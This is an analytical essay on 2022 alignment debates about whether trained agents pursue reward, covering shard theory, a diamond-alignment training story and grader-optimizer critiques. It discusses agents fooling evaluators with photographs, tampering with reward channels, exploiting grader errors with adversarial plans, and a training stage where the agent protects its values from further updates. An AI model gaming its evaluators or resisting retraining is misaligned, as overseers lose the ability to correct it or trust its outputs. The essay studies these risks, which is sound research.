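Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action the agent took, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gave that action. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the log of that probability fastest. $R$ is the reward, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. More elaborate methods such as PPO compare the reward with the expected reward and limit how far one update can go, but they keep this basic form.

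Take a policy with two actions and one adjustable number, called a logit, for each. The policy turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so two equal logits give each action a probability of 0.50. The agent happens to take the first action and earns a reward of 1. For this kind of policy, the gradient is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for the first logit and −0.50 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first logit rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.50 = 0.05 and the second falls by 0.05. The new probability of the first action is

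$$\frac{e^{0.05}}{e^{0.05} + e^{-0.05}} \approx 0.525$$

A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 0.550, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.475. The reward multiplies a direction that the network and the action have already fixed. The policy never receives the reward as an input, and its parameters don't store it.

A slightly bigger toy example shows why this matters for goals. Suppose the logit for approaching an object is the sum of two weights, one that applies if the object is a diamond and one that applies if it is shiny. Both weights start at 0, and the logit for staying put is always 0. The agent approaches a shiny diamond and gets a reward of 1. Each weight rises by 0.05, so the logit is now 0.1 and the probability of approaching another shiny diamond is again 0.525. But the agent has also become a little more likely to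 approach a piece of chrome. The same reward updated both weights, so you can't tell from it which property the trainer had in mind.

You could add a third weight that applies when the network predicts reward. If the network already makes such predictions, and makes one as the agent approaches the diamond, this weight also rises by 0.05. The formula therefore shows only that the update doesn't favor a goal of getting reward, which has to compete with every other property present when the reward arrived. It doesn't prove that training produces diamond-seekers.

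In November 2022, Turner corrected his original claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which is not true of policy gradients in general. In the toy example, both weights were 0 when the agent approached the diamond, so neither contributed to the decision, yet the update raised both. In the corrected essay, he describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

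### From the formula to a prediction

Turner's claim that agents won't mainly value reward depends on which properties they usually come to value instead. He imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the updates strengthen its responses to those. Later the robot works out that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since it has no history of making decisions for the sake of reward. It may also predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash alone, which is a bad result according to its current values.

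One objection is that the robot might think about reward from the start. Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room might equally think about blue walls, and asks why anyone should single out either thought. The comparison isn't quite fair, because reward accompanies every rewarded action by construction, while trainers can repaint the walls between tasks. He partly grants this elsewhere in the essay. Training on both mazes and sonnets would strengthen each particular skill only in its own setting, but it could strengthen thinking about reward in both.

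The textbook theorems that seem to favour the opposite prediction assume that the algorithm covers every state and action, whereas a real agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. Under that assumption, they prove that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of values for all states and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world would be enormously rewarding, its value eventually reaches your current state, and the resulting policy is to travel there and take it. Turner points out that people's learning doesn't force them to do this.

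A more serious argument is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should favour policies that aim at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly don't aim at it. He adds that if the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for reaching the goal.

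That second answer works only while the reward and the goal match. In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Christiano argued that a policy that chooses whatever will bring reward tends to outperform one that tries to do the task, so he usually expects gradient descent to select the reward-seeking policy over time. He doubted that gaps in the agent's exploration could prevent this unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

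Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, thought reward and task might only have to match for the first few examples. From those the agent could come to like the task, the reward or both, and he considered it hard to predict which. If it comes to like the task, and by then understands its own situation, it can avoid experiences that would change that preference. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the thread, found this plausible where reward and task differ only in rare and dramatic cases, such as the agent taking over its own reward. He found it much less plausible where small differences are everywhere. When people rate an agent's work, the agent can almost always do slightly better by working out what they will rate highest.

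The diamond evaluator has both kinds of gap. An agent could fool it with a photograph, but careful trainers might keep photographs out of reach. The evaluator also gives lower scores to dusty stones at the edge of the frame, so an agent that mines a diamond and then polishes it for the camera gets more reward than one that only mines. An agent can discover this without exploring strange plans, so Turner's argument gives less protection against it.

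His conclusion is weaker than the essay's title suggests. He expects intelligent agents to have some secondary interest in reward, acknowledges that some people strongly value it, and says he holds his model of how such interests form weakly. If a young agent might press the reward button by accident, he advises keeping the button away until the agent can predict what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib.

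### A training story for diamonds

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) gives a detailed story of how ordinary training might produce an AI that cares about diamonds. Turner wrote it in response to a comment that he had criticized existing approaches in much more detail than he had considered alternatives. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and he expected many of the details to be wrong. The AI in the story kills everyone, but that doesn't count as a failure here because the story is only about whether the agent acquires the intended goal and keeps it.

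The story uses the vocabulary of shard theory, an account of values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope and others. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, such as a pull towards sweets when sweets are nearby. The training goes through five stages:

1. The engineers train a large network to predict images, text and other data, then train it to imitate people controlling a robot. Both sets of data contain more diamonds than usual, and some of the people walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the end the network has a concept of diamonds that resembles the human one, and it has never received a reward.
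2. The engineers now use policy gradients and reward the robot for approaching diamonds. Since the concept exists already, the easiest change to the network is probably something like "if a diamond is near, go to it". To rule out cruder rules, they also penalize the robot for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects that aren't diamonds.
3. The tasks get harder, with mazes and simulated chess games, and each ends near a diamond. The tasks differ but the diamonds are always there, so the diamond shard gains the most. The engineers also offer gambles. Taking two diamonds for certain brings a penalty, while taking a 50% chance of five brings a reward, which pushes the agent towards the option with more diamonds on average.
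4. The agent learns how its own training works and can predict how further updates would change it. A plan that would make it care less about diamonds leads to fewer diamonds, so it rejects the plan and starts to protect its values.
5. Its shards settle their conflicts. One of them might want to look at a nearby diamond while another wants to fetch a hundred distant ones before the chance is gone, and both do better under a common policy. The agent ends up with a stable set of values in which diamonds dominate.

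The two-weight toy model illustrates the penalties in stage 2. After one reward for approaching a shiny diamond, the diamond and shininess weights are each 0.05. If the agent then approaches a sapphire and gets −1, only the shininess weight is active, so it falls to about 0.001 while the diamond weight stays at 0.05. Together, the two examples separate properties that one example could not. Turner suggested that researchers could also look inside the network and adjust the scenes until only the diamond concept distinguishes the rewarded cases from the penalized ones.

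He thinks this avoids the old problem of defining a diamond exactly. The agent acts on whatever its network represents as a diamond, so typical diamonds attract it most. He also argues that training at stage 2 is "honest", because an agent that knows nothing about its training can't behave well merely to keep its values from changing.

The diamond shard has to be in place before stage 4, when the agent understands training well enough to want to influence it. Turner lists open questions about nearly every step, including how to ensure that the diamond shard forms and whether it survives large changes in how the agent sees itself. For example, an agent that thinks it is a robot and then discovers that it is running on a distributed server farm may no longer know what being "near" a diamond means. He regards these as normal research problems, and some, such as which shard forms first, can be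 studied in systems much weaker than the one in the story.

One commenter objected that the story barely explains the hard part, which is how reflexes such as walking towards a visible diamond turn into shards that negotiate almost like people. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial, though somewhat smaller than the commenter claimed.

In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected the agent to acquire various related goals, concerning glittering things, stylishly cut stones or closeness to diamonds rather than their existence. Turner asked why "rather than" and not "in addition to". He also named a badly formed diamond shard as one of the main ways he expected the story to fail, but hoped that fairly simple interventions would fix it.

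### The message and what it refers to

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, published a month after Turner's essay on reward, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue formally for almost the opposite conclusion. They consider an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Its designers send it a large reward to indicate that something about the world pleases them, and the agent must work out what. It could hypothesize that the reward stands for the state of the world, or that sending the reward was itself what pleased the designers. According to the paper, no observation can refute the second hypothesis, and an agent that takes it seriously has a reason to intervene in how its reward reaches it.

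Suppose the diamond agent puts up the photograph to test whether its goal is diamonds or a good camera image. The score should be 0 if the goal is diamonds and high if it is the image. The evaluator returns 1.0. To the agent, this is clear evidence that the goal is the image, and every further test of this kind will give the same result. The designers know that the 1.0 was a mistake, but they can only tell the agent so through the same channel that produced it.

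In The Decoder's account of the work, the agent gets its reward from a number that a camera reads off a "magic box". The agent can never be quite certain that the camera will keep reading a 1, since an asteroid or a meddling human might damage the camera. Using more energy can always reduce that risk a little further, which puts the agent in competition with people for all available energy.

Cohen and colleagues derive this, under a few assumptions, for an advanced agent that plans in an unknown environment. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asked whether researchers could design agents that avoid those assumptions. The argument assumes an agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal, keeps several hypotheses about what that evidence means, and plans according to those it has not ruled out. Hutter and Everitt had earlier dealt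 with this type of agent by restricting which actions it may consider.

A policy trained with REINFORCE isn't designed to do any of this. The update in the toy example raised the diamond weight without comparing explanations of the reward, and a network trained only in this way may never represent the question of what its trainers meant. Turner makes the same point about AIXI. He accepts that it would seek reward but doesn't regard it as the limit that real trained agents approach. So this objection applies to agents that form hypotheses about reward. It would also apply to Turner's agent if training built such reasoning into the network and made its decisions depend on the answer. His account therefore requires the diamond shard to guide the agent's decisions before that reasoning does.

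### Whether the order of learning can help

In Demski's view, wireheading is a concern because no feedback can count against it. Suppose reward comes from diamonds in one model of the situation, and from the process that actually issues it in another. If the two models are equally competent, the second predicts reward at least as well as the first on every occasion. Designers can penalize many bad behaviours, but they can't use reward to penalize predicting reward accurately.

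Turner replied that this overlooks timing. When behaviour gets rewarded may matter more than which behaviour gets rewarded. If the agent comes to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training, by the time it learns about the reward process there may be almost no pressure left to care about it. The formula shows how this would work, because each update is proportional to one minus the probability of the rewarded action. That probability was 0.50 in the toy example. Once the diamond weight has raised it to 0.99, a reward-tracking weight that only now becomes active gains just 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 from each reward instead of 0.05. Turner calls this being "gradient-starved".

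The starvation ends if the agent tries the photograph, because the scene contains no diamond. The diamond weight is then inactive and doesn't make the rewarded action likely in advance, so the reward-tracking weight gains its full share. Turner therefore needs an agent that consistently avoids the photograph because it prefers diamonds.

Demski answered, with low confidence, that the order of the data probably matters little in deep networks. In a very large network, each update moves the parameters only slightly, and within such a small region a given piece of data has almost the same effect whenever it arrives. He suggested it is closer to the truth to say that all the hypotheses are present from the start and the data select among them. He thought this might hold more for language models than for reinforcement learning.

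A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* develops the same worry at length, but adds that engineers usually train larger networks on more data, which could restore some of the effect of order. The commenter found Turner's overall claim too good to be true, because it requires gradient descent to differ from ideal learning in just the ways that alignment needs. Turner replied that being too good to be true is not a mechanism that would stop it from working.

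He also told Demski that the argument about order proves too much. An agent could come to care about diamonds, find out about its training, and set its own learning rate to zero before the next update. After that, no data could make it care about anything else. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that order never matters, but it concerns an agent that already values diamonds and controls its training. The dispute is mostly about how an agent would come to have those values and that control.

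They disagreed more deeply about whether to frame the question in terms of prediction. Turner thought that reinforcement learning doesn't build a predictor of reward into the agent, and that one should ask instead which influences on its decisions make rewarded actions more likely. If so, the part of Demski's argument that compares predictions applies only to agents that hold hypotheses about reward. But we can restate the rest for policies. A policy that succeeds at getting reward gets rewarded, whatever it did and why, so training can't penalize it for that success, whether it uses REINFORCE, human ratings or any other signal. On its own, this shows that training wouldn't select against such a policy, but leaves open whether training would produce one.

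Turner had dismissed much of the formal work on wireheading and wanted researchers to ask which sequence of rewards would strengthen the right shards. Demski thought they would first need a clear account of what they were trying to teach. Without it, someone might penalize an agent for tampering with its circuits but overlook that it can still manipulate the person who gives the reward.

### When the trainers misjudge a stone

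John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought most of the individual pieces of the diamond story were basically right. But in his comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he said its main flaw was the assumption that people would label every training example correctly. Where they make mistakes, a shard that follows their labelling will match the reward and the diamond shard won't. The reverse almost never happens, so over time training should favour the shard that games the task by following the labels.

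Pope doubted that the agent would learn anything as remote as the labelling process. He wrote that people, including neuroscientists, don't usually end up pursuing the activity of their own reward circuits. People don't even discover these circuits from experience and have to read about them. Similarly, neural networks tend to memorize exceptions to a simple rule before they infer what causes those exceptions.

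Wentworth partly accepted this and narrowed his claim, saying that the agent only has to pick up some simple pattern in the mistakes, not understand the whole process. OpenAI's robot did this when it held its manipulator in front of the object. Turner then asked what would go wrong if a trainer rewarded 99% of approaches to cut gems and only 90% of approaches to uncut ones. Wentworth said little would, because withholding a deserved reward is harmless, and the dangerous error is rewarding something the trainers wouldn't want, such as a convincing fake.

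The toy makes the asymmetry visible. Give it one weight for real diamonds and another for objects that the trainer would take for diamonds:

| The agent approaches | Reward | Diamond weight afterwards | Look-alike weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real diamond that looks like one | 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Convincing glass | 1 | 0.050 | 0.099 |
| A real diamond that looks like a pebble | −1 | 0.001 | 0.099 |

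After three examples, the diamond weight has fallen almost to zero. Penalizing glass too helps only if the trainer can tell that it is glass.

I chose these three cases to be unfavourable, of course, and Turner expected errors to be rare.

With a thousand correctly rewarded diamonds and one piece of glass, both weights in the toy model would end up at about 2.6, differing by at most 0.05. This resembles his own guess that the intended value weakens smoothly as mistakes accumulate. Wentworth instead expected a shard's influence to grow exponentially with how well it fits the rewards, so that even a small set of exploitable errors would let the look-alike shard dominate.

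Pope and Turner also expected the agent to end up with many shards, so that a taste for look-alikes would exist alongside the concern for diamonds rather than replace it. Turner added that other training tasks, such as text games in which the agent collects diamonds, would strengthen the diamond shard without involving a stone's appearance. Wentworth didn't see why many shards would help. If all of them are imperfect, some action probably exploits most of them, because conditions that make one proxy fail tend to make similar ones fail. In the toy model, an agent with both weights at 2.6 still approaches a lone piece of glass about 93% of the time.

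Even with perfect labels, rewarding the agent for approaching diamonds never rewards it for making any. Wentworth thought the agent might only want to be near diamonds, or might even come to dislike those that are far away. He proposed rewarding it for causing more diamond to exist. Turner was willing to add diamond synthesis to the training, but thought the agent would probably come to want to make diamonds anyway, just as he likes the idea of building structures around stars despite never having been rewarded for it.

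Wentworth observed that these flaws are easy to find if you assume that the agent will pursue whatever generated its reward, and easy to miss otherwise. Turner preferred to ask whether the training directly rewards the behaviour that the designers want. Both approaches find the piece of glass. A mistaken reward strengthens the wrong weight whether or not the agent knows where rewards come from, so Wentworth's objection applies to every training signal that people or their instruments can get wrong.

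By the end of the discussion, Turner accepted that designers may have to be quite skilful in rewarding the situations the agent actually meets. He still hoped to avoid needing an evaluator that gives no undeserved high score to any plan the AI could imagine, a more demanding requirement that he considered hopeless to meet.

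## Late 2022: the case against agents that seek high grades for plans

In three essays in late 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Turner explained why he thought this requirement was hopeless. The essays concern a common design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Designers who want diamonds look for a grader whose scores track how many diamonds a plan would produce, then train the actor to propose plans that score as highly as possible.

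If the training works perfectly, the designers get an actor whose only final aim is a high grade. Turner calls such an actor a grader-optimizer. It will make diamonds as long as that is the best way to get high grades. But if the grader makes a mistake that some other plan could exploit for a higher grade, the actor prefers that plan. Researchers call an input that exploits such a mistake "adversarial". A grader-optimizer searches for adversarial inputs whatever its designers meant the grader to measure.

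### Two children and their mother

Turner's main example is a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can choose what he will care about. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, while "value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well.

Evaluation-child runs each plan past a mental model of his mother. The model predicts the plan's consequences, rates them for hard work and for good behaviour, and adds the two ratings. He follows the plan with the highest total. At first he acts just like value-child, but he gradually learns more about his mother. She has a crush on his gym teacher, and the model mistakenly gives a slightly higher rating to plans that keep him near the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there. Later he understands her judgment well enough to find that if he scribbles certain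 symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

Turner expects a catastrophe if evaluation-child becomes superintelligent. A sufficiently persuasive argument could make the model return the largest number it can represent, and building another AI to deliver that argument might take evaluation-child fewer steps than delivering it himself. Plans that reach the top rating in fewer steps leave more of their other steps free to vary, so most top-rated plans would involve building that AI. Even if evaluation-child picked among them at random, he would probably build it, and his aim gives him no reason to care what else it does.

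Value-child also gets smarter, but he drops any plan that he expects to involve slacking off, so he has nothing to gain from the blackboard. Turner claims only that if something goes wrong with value-child, it won't be because the boy was looking for ways to fool his mother's judgment.

Evaluation-child can plan this way without tampering with his mother, since he only consults a model of her. The grader doesn't even have to exist. An agent could grade plans by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them after some thought, even though he is dead. This problem is therefore different from reward tampering, and scoring futures with the present evaluator doesn't solve it.

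Turner connects the problem to the "optimizer's curse": someone who picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one that looks better than it is, and the effect grows with the number of options. He thinks this is usually a mild problem. If he compares three research directions and is grumpy when he considers the second, he may choose badly, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal. A grader-optimizer has an extreme form of the problem because it deliberately searches for errors in the evaluation.

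Turner also points out that the difficulty doesn't seem to depend on the goal. A grader that a superintelligent actor can't fool looks about as hard to build for petting dogs or moving a single strawberry as for human values. He concludes that the difficulty comes from the design. But the same pattern would appear if a much smarter agent's work were hard to judge whatever the task, which is closer to what his main critic, Rohin Shah, believed.

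Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. He considered several repairs:

- Designers could make the actor and the grader smarter together. This relies on plans being easier to judge than to invent, which may not hold when the actor knows how the grader works and writes its plans to fool it.
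- The actor could settle for any plan above a threshold, but some terrible plans would pass too.
- It could draw at random from the best few percent of some set of plans. The designers would then have to find a set whose best few percent mostly involve real diamonds.
- A commenter suggested a varied group of graders that have to agree. Turner replied that the actor would still be trying to trick every one of them.

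Turner makes a similar objection to agents that have no separate actor and search all possible plans for the one that maximizes a fixed utility function. If the function counts the diamonds that exist in a hundred years, the easiest plan may be to have many diamonds exist briefly on that date. The function could instead be the utility that a group of enhanced humans writes down after deliberating about each plan for 5,000 years. Turner expects that at least one of the vast number of plans would impair their minds and make them write down a huge number early.

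Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, said that in their place he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully upgrading himself and his AI helpers. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate the plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Turner answered that anything short of a perfectly robust procedure gets hacked. He didn't show how a plan could hack a grader that won't read it. But a grader that often refuses to read plans will also reject many good ones.

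### Bill and his diamonds

Many agents score plans without being grader-optimizers, so Turner wrote two short scenes to show the difference.

In one, Bill finds his workshop windows shattered and his diamonds gone. He thinks of calling the police, then spends a few more seconds considering alternatives so that he doesn't commit to his first idea too early. He decides against thinking up more explanations for the theft because he expects this would slightly lower his chance of working out in time where the diamonds went.

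In the other, Bill lies on his bed and wants only to believe he has real diamonds. As a boy he would imagine plans such as "I go to school and also have tons of diamonds", which briefly convinced him he had found a way to get them. Now he studies psychology and neuroscience to get better at deluding himself.

Only the second Bill is a grader-optimizer. Turner draws the same distinction in his own planning. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he has graded five plans in order to have fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun. He would then gladly accept a plan that tricked him into expecting fun that never came.

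Turner's objection doesn't apply to training rewards either, since they change an agent's parameters and need not become its aim. He objects to training an agent whose intended aim is to get high grades, but not to using a grader to train an agent to care about diamonds.

Turner is also less worried when the agent has few options. Christiano's approval-directed agents rate single actions, and if there are only a handful, probably none will fool the overseer badly. But if an "action" can be three paragraphs of English, Turner expects a smart agent to find seriously adversarial actions. With a vocabulary of only a thousand words, there are 10<sup>900</sup> possible texts of 300 words. Most are gibberish, but that still leaves the agent plenty to search.

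Someone objected that the argument proves too much. A grader could give a score of 1 for sitting in a chair and chewing gum in one exactly specified way, and 0 for everything else. An agent that maximizes this score does just what the designers wanted. Turner agreed and narrowed his claim to cases where the designers want a plan that they couldn't have specified themselves. (Everitt and colleagues had made much the same concession about reward functions that reward only a known course of behaviour.)

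Dai then asked about an idealized grader, such as a simulated civilization of very wise people. The grader could work out which program the AI should run, then compare text to check plans and approve only "run this program, then shut down". Turner granted that this might work if comparing text was enough. He tentatively thought it wouldn't be, because the simulated people would also need to understand the actor's situation to be sure the plan ran their program and not a dangerous one in another programming language.

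### High grades and good outcomes

cfoster0 offered a more precise test. Suppose a grader has two parts, one that predicts the outcome of a plan and another that scores the predicted outcome. An agent could then want its plans to receive high grades, or it could want real outcomes that the scoring rule counts as good. These aims come apart when the prediction is wrong.

For example, imagine that the grade is the predicted number of diamonds. The predictor works well, except that it forecasts a million diamonds for any plan containing a certain long equation. The agent knows about this fault.

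| Plan | Grade | Diamonds the agent really expects |
|---|---|---|
| Mine carefully | 10 | 10 |
| Write out the equation and go home | 1,000,000 | 0 |

An agent that wants high grades writes out the equation, while one that wants outcomes with many diamonds goes mining and would probably also like to repair the predictor. Both have the same scoring rule, but cfoster0 counts only the agent that wants high grades as a grader-optimizer.

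Dewey's observation-utility agent is harder to classify. It picks the action with the highest expected value of $U$ under its own probabilities, which fits either aim. Dewey defended the agent as one that picks actions leading to futures that score highly under $U$, which suggests it aims at outcomes. However, the formula gives the agent no way to question its own predictions, so it will take an action if a large enough prediction error favours it.

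Turner discussed Demski's version of this agent, in which the planner runs each imagined future through the present evaluator. He said it doesn't escape his argument, because evaluation-child does the same with his model of his mother. An observation-utility agent that searches all plans also fits the fixed-utility design he rejects, so he opposes it whether or not it strictly counts as a grader-optimizer.

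In the diamond example, the classification makes no difference to what the agent does. The evaluator scores camera images, so an agent that wants outcomes the evaluator counts as good will put up the photograph without making any wrong prediction. Its goal is about images in the world, so it can pass cfoster0's test and still fail to make diamonds, which is what worried Shah.

### Working at cross-purposes

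Turner also appeals to the "non-adversarial principle", a design rule against building a computation that is trying to hurt you, even if you expect to contain it. In the actor–grader design, the actor tries to trick the grader while the grader tries to avoid being tricked. This wastes effort even when the grader wins, just as it would be wasteful to build a toaster with a tiny refrigerator that cools the toast.

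He thinks grading would be awkward even without tricks. A simulated person asked to grade a plan to help at a soup kitchen might say 20, without knowing what grades other copies of that person are giving to other plans. An actor that can see all the grades could pick a plan that got a high one by accident.

Shah didn't accept that a grader-optimizer is in conflict with itself. If it never reflects on its grader, it just pursues high grades. He counted AIXI as such an agent, since its reward comes from outside, and saw no reason to think AIXI would do better by its own standards if it stopped pursuing high grades. If the agent does reflect, it will be as careful about its aim as any other agent. The Bill who wants to believe he has diamonds might study consciousness before putting electrodes in his brain, to make sure he would still be the one enjoying the belief.

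cfoster0 had argued that even a badly aligned agent would abandon grader-optimization on reflection, and he conceded that this claimed too much. The conflict that remains is between the agent and its designers. Shah said that values-executors, whose decisions are steered by an object-level goal, have this conflict too. The designers try to make the goal match what they want, while the agent looks for whatever satisfies the goal it actually has. When cfoster0 replied that a values-executor has no special reason to widen the gap between the two, Shah answered that a grader-optimizer has no special reason to widen the gap between grades and diamonds either.

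### Values that steer the search

Turner still had to explain how an intelligent planner could work without looking for the highest-scoring plan. He did so with a detailed story about value-child's first day at school. The boy's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite, and he predicts that if he stays, he will daydream in math class and learn less. This conflicts with his new concern for hard work, so he traces the problem to the conversation and leaves by asking one of them about a homework problem. He would rate this plan highly for hard work, but he found it by trying to work hard rather than by aiming for a high rating.

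In Turner's account, a value consists of shards, the learned influences from his diamond story. Someone who values candy might have thousands of small shards, such as a habit of looking for candy when hungry. If you removed the one that makes him salivate at the word "candy", he would still love candy. Turner also doubts that any part of this person's brain computes a number whose maximum corresponds to a future full of candy. Some bizarre stimulus would more likely be what made his candy-related neurons fire as hard as possible. For this reason, Turner calls the idea of maximizing a value a "type error".

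His sketch of a program for a diamond-valuing agent starts with a plan to do nothing. It generates five possible changes, adopts one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The program grades plans, but the plan it arrives at may be to search in some other way. Enough rounds of improvement can reach almost any plan, even with only five changes considered at a time, so the safety has to come from how the agent chooses where to search.

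Here Turner relies on the agent's ability to think about its own thinking. cfoster0 observed that a program that lists all plans and runs the best-scoring one predicts what each plan would lead to, but not what would happen if it chose plans this way. An agent that wanted diamonds and considered the effects of the method itself would predict that it will turn up a plan that fools the agent's own judgment. Such a plan leads to fewer diamonds, so the agent avoids the method. A grader-optimizer that makes the same prediction doesn't have this reason to avoid it, because a plan that fools the grader gets the high grade it wants.

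This doesn't protect the agent from honest mistakes. tailcalled, another forum contributor, imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him work harder, and dying after asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen. He added that one of an agent's values can distort how it pursues another. For example, a taste for luxury might lead an agent to see a golden laptop as a way to stimulate the economy and help people. He expected such conflicts to disappear once the agent was smart enough to reconcile its values.

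Dai wasn't convinced that such agents are safe. When he considers more plans himself, he is more likely to find an unusually good one, but also one that he wrongly believes is good. He thought he could respond by searching more carefully and by improving his judgment so that he could safely search more widely. But he asked whether it would still make sense to say he wasn't a grader-optimizer if he did both and ended up considering a great many plans.

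Turner said yes, because the wide search would still serve some other goal. Someone in Dai's position wouldn't be keen to receive the plan he would rate highest of all, except perhaps out of curiosity. The motives do differ, but the trade-off Dai described remains. Dai pointed out that people have the kind of values Turner recommends and still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as human society might have to search as much as society does, and would perhaps be just as prone to dangerous ideas. Turner replied that most such cases involve other people trying to persuade the victim, though Dai's examples from religion made him think dangerous ideas are more common than he had assumed.

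Dai's idea of improving his own judgment raises a puzzle, since the only standard available seems to be that same judgment. Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, asked him what standard he would use and proposed an answer. Suppose the agent is loyal to an ideal utility function $U_{\text{ideal}}$ that it can't compute, and uses an evaluator $\text{Eval}$ to approximate it. The agent can use $\text{Eval}$ to assess the plan "search widely and do whatever $\text{Eval}$ scores highest". It knows that $\text{Eval}$ is imperfect, so it expects the search to find something that scores well on $\text{Eval}$ and badly on $U_{\text{ideal}}$, and it gives the plan a low rating. It would also replace $\text{Eval}$ with another evaluator that it believed was closer to $U_{\text{ideal}}$.

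This explains how an agent can use a flawed evaluator and also guard against its flaws. Dai found the explanation tempting but didn't know what his own ideal utility function was, so he couldn't say what he would be approximating. In practice, he tries to improve his judgment by looking for patterns in his past mistakes, thinking through ethical dilemmas and talking to other people. Turner didn't think people need an ideal function. He thought their ordinary values also steer their efforts to judge better.

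(Steven Byrnes objected that Turner's real target was graders that are simple and never updated, an argument that belongs with the later work on agents that learn from reward and also score plans.)

### The same mistake made during training

Shah agreed that an agent that searches for plans with high grades will tend to find errors in the grader, but he disagreed that designers should therefore prefer something like value-child. He argued that any useful AI has to select its plans strongly for something, and that in nearly every promising proposal, people supply the information about what is good. The danger is that a grader-optimizer tricks the evaluator or that a values-executor ends up with the wrong values. Turner had described only the first danger, so in Shah's view he hadn't shown which design was better.

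The mother might, for example, produce "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Or the trainers of a diamond agent might reward it for a picture they mistake for a real diamond, and so make it care more about pictures. They might also reward the agent for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". That thought led to diamonds in training, but later the agent might fill the universe with clear quartz.

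He didn't think it would help if an agent considered only two or three plans at a time, because the process that generates those plans has already done most of the selecting. If nothing selects them strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable.

Shah also thought Turner was underestimating graders. A grader can make mistakes and still be good enough, provided the agent can't exploit them. Designers could also let the grader see all the reasoning behind a plan, or even the agent's whole training history. If it saw only "synthesize this DNA sequence and release it in a pond", even a careful grader could easily approve something terrible. A good grader would also reject plans that made the agent much smarter without improving the grader to match.

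Giving a grader this much insight isn't easy, but Shah thought the trainers of a values-executor need it too, because otherwise they won't notice when they are rewarding a picture. He would therefore continue the same oversight research in either case. This research includes debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge; iterated amplification, in which people use AI help to judge harder and harder tasks; and interpretability, which studies what happens inside a network.

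He wanted to oversee training with a robust grader and let the agent's motives turn out however they would, not to build a grader-optimizer on purpose. He thought most systems in the near to medium term would probably end up with object-level goals. If one optimized for the robust grader instead, that seemed acceptable to him.

### How exact a goal has to be

Turner replied that values don't have to be exactly right. He gave the example of two people fanatical about diamonds, one who prefers pink stones and one who prefers white. He expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds. A superintelligent agent that wants high evaluations of diamond production probably won't make them, even if the evaluator is very good. He concludes that caring about evaluations is a different kind of error from caring about slightly different diamonds.

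He told Shah that an AI with Shah's current values would probably do about as well as one with the values Shah would hold after ideal reflection. But if an AI searches for plans that Shah would rate highly, a single plan that he badly overrates can ruin the outcome. Values can even be wrong in some situations without doing much harm. If a strange impulse took over Turner's decisions whenever he saw a certain QR code, his life would probably go much as before.

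Shah said he had never claimed that values must be perfect. Removing one small habit from a concern for diamonds does little damage, but he was worried that training might create a concern for pictures. Turner had said that values do the optimizing and that the agent doesn't search for ways to fool them. Shah answered that this is what makes a wrong value dangerous, since an agent that cares about pictures will use its full intelligence to get them.

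I think both points are correct, because they concern different errors. The agent with the pink preference still makes diamonds, while the one that cares about pictures may make none. Turner shows that a goal can differ from the intended one in many ways and still lead to diamonds, whereas a grader-optimizer exploits any overrated plan it can find. We can't infer from this how often training would produce the harmless kind of error.

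### Which inputs, and for how long

The two designs are easier to compare if we ask on which inputs the evaluator must be right, and for how long.

| | Grader-optimizer | Values-executor |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the evaluator must be right | Every plan the agent can find | Situations the agent meets in training |
| How long | For as long as the agent makes plans, even after it gets much smarter | Until the agent has the intended goal and can protect it |
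| Errors that do the damage | One bad plan with a grade above every good plan | Mistaken rewards that build a harmful goal |

The difference can be very large. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and chooses among ten actions at each, giving it 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans. If the evaluator badly overrates one plan in a billion, it overrates a hundred billion of them. An agent that tries a million plans at random in training has only about a 0.1% chance of trying one of those.

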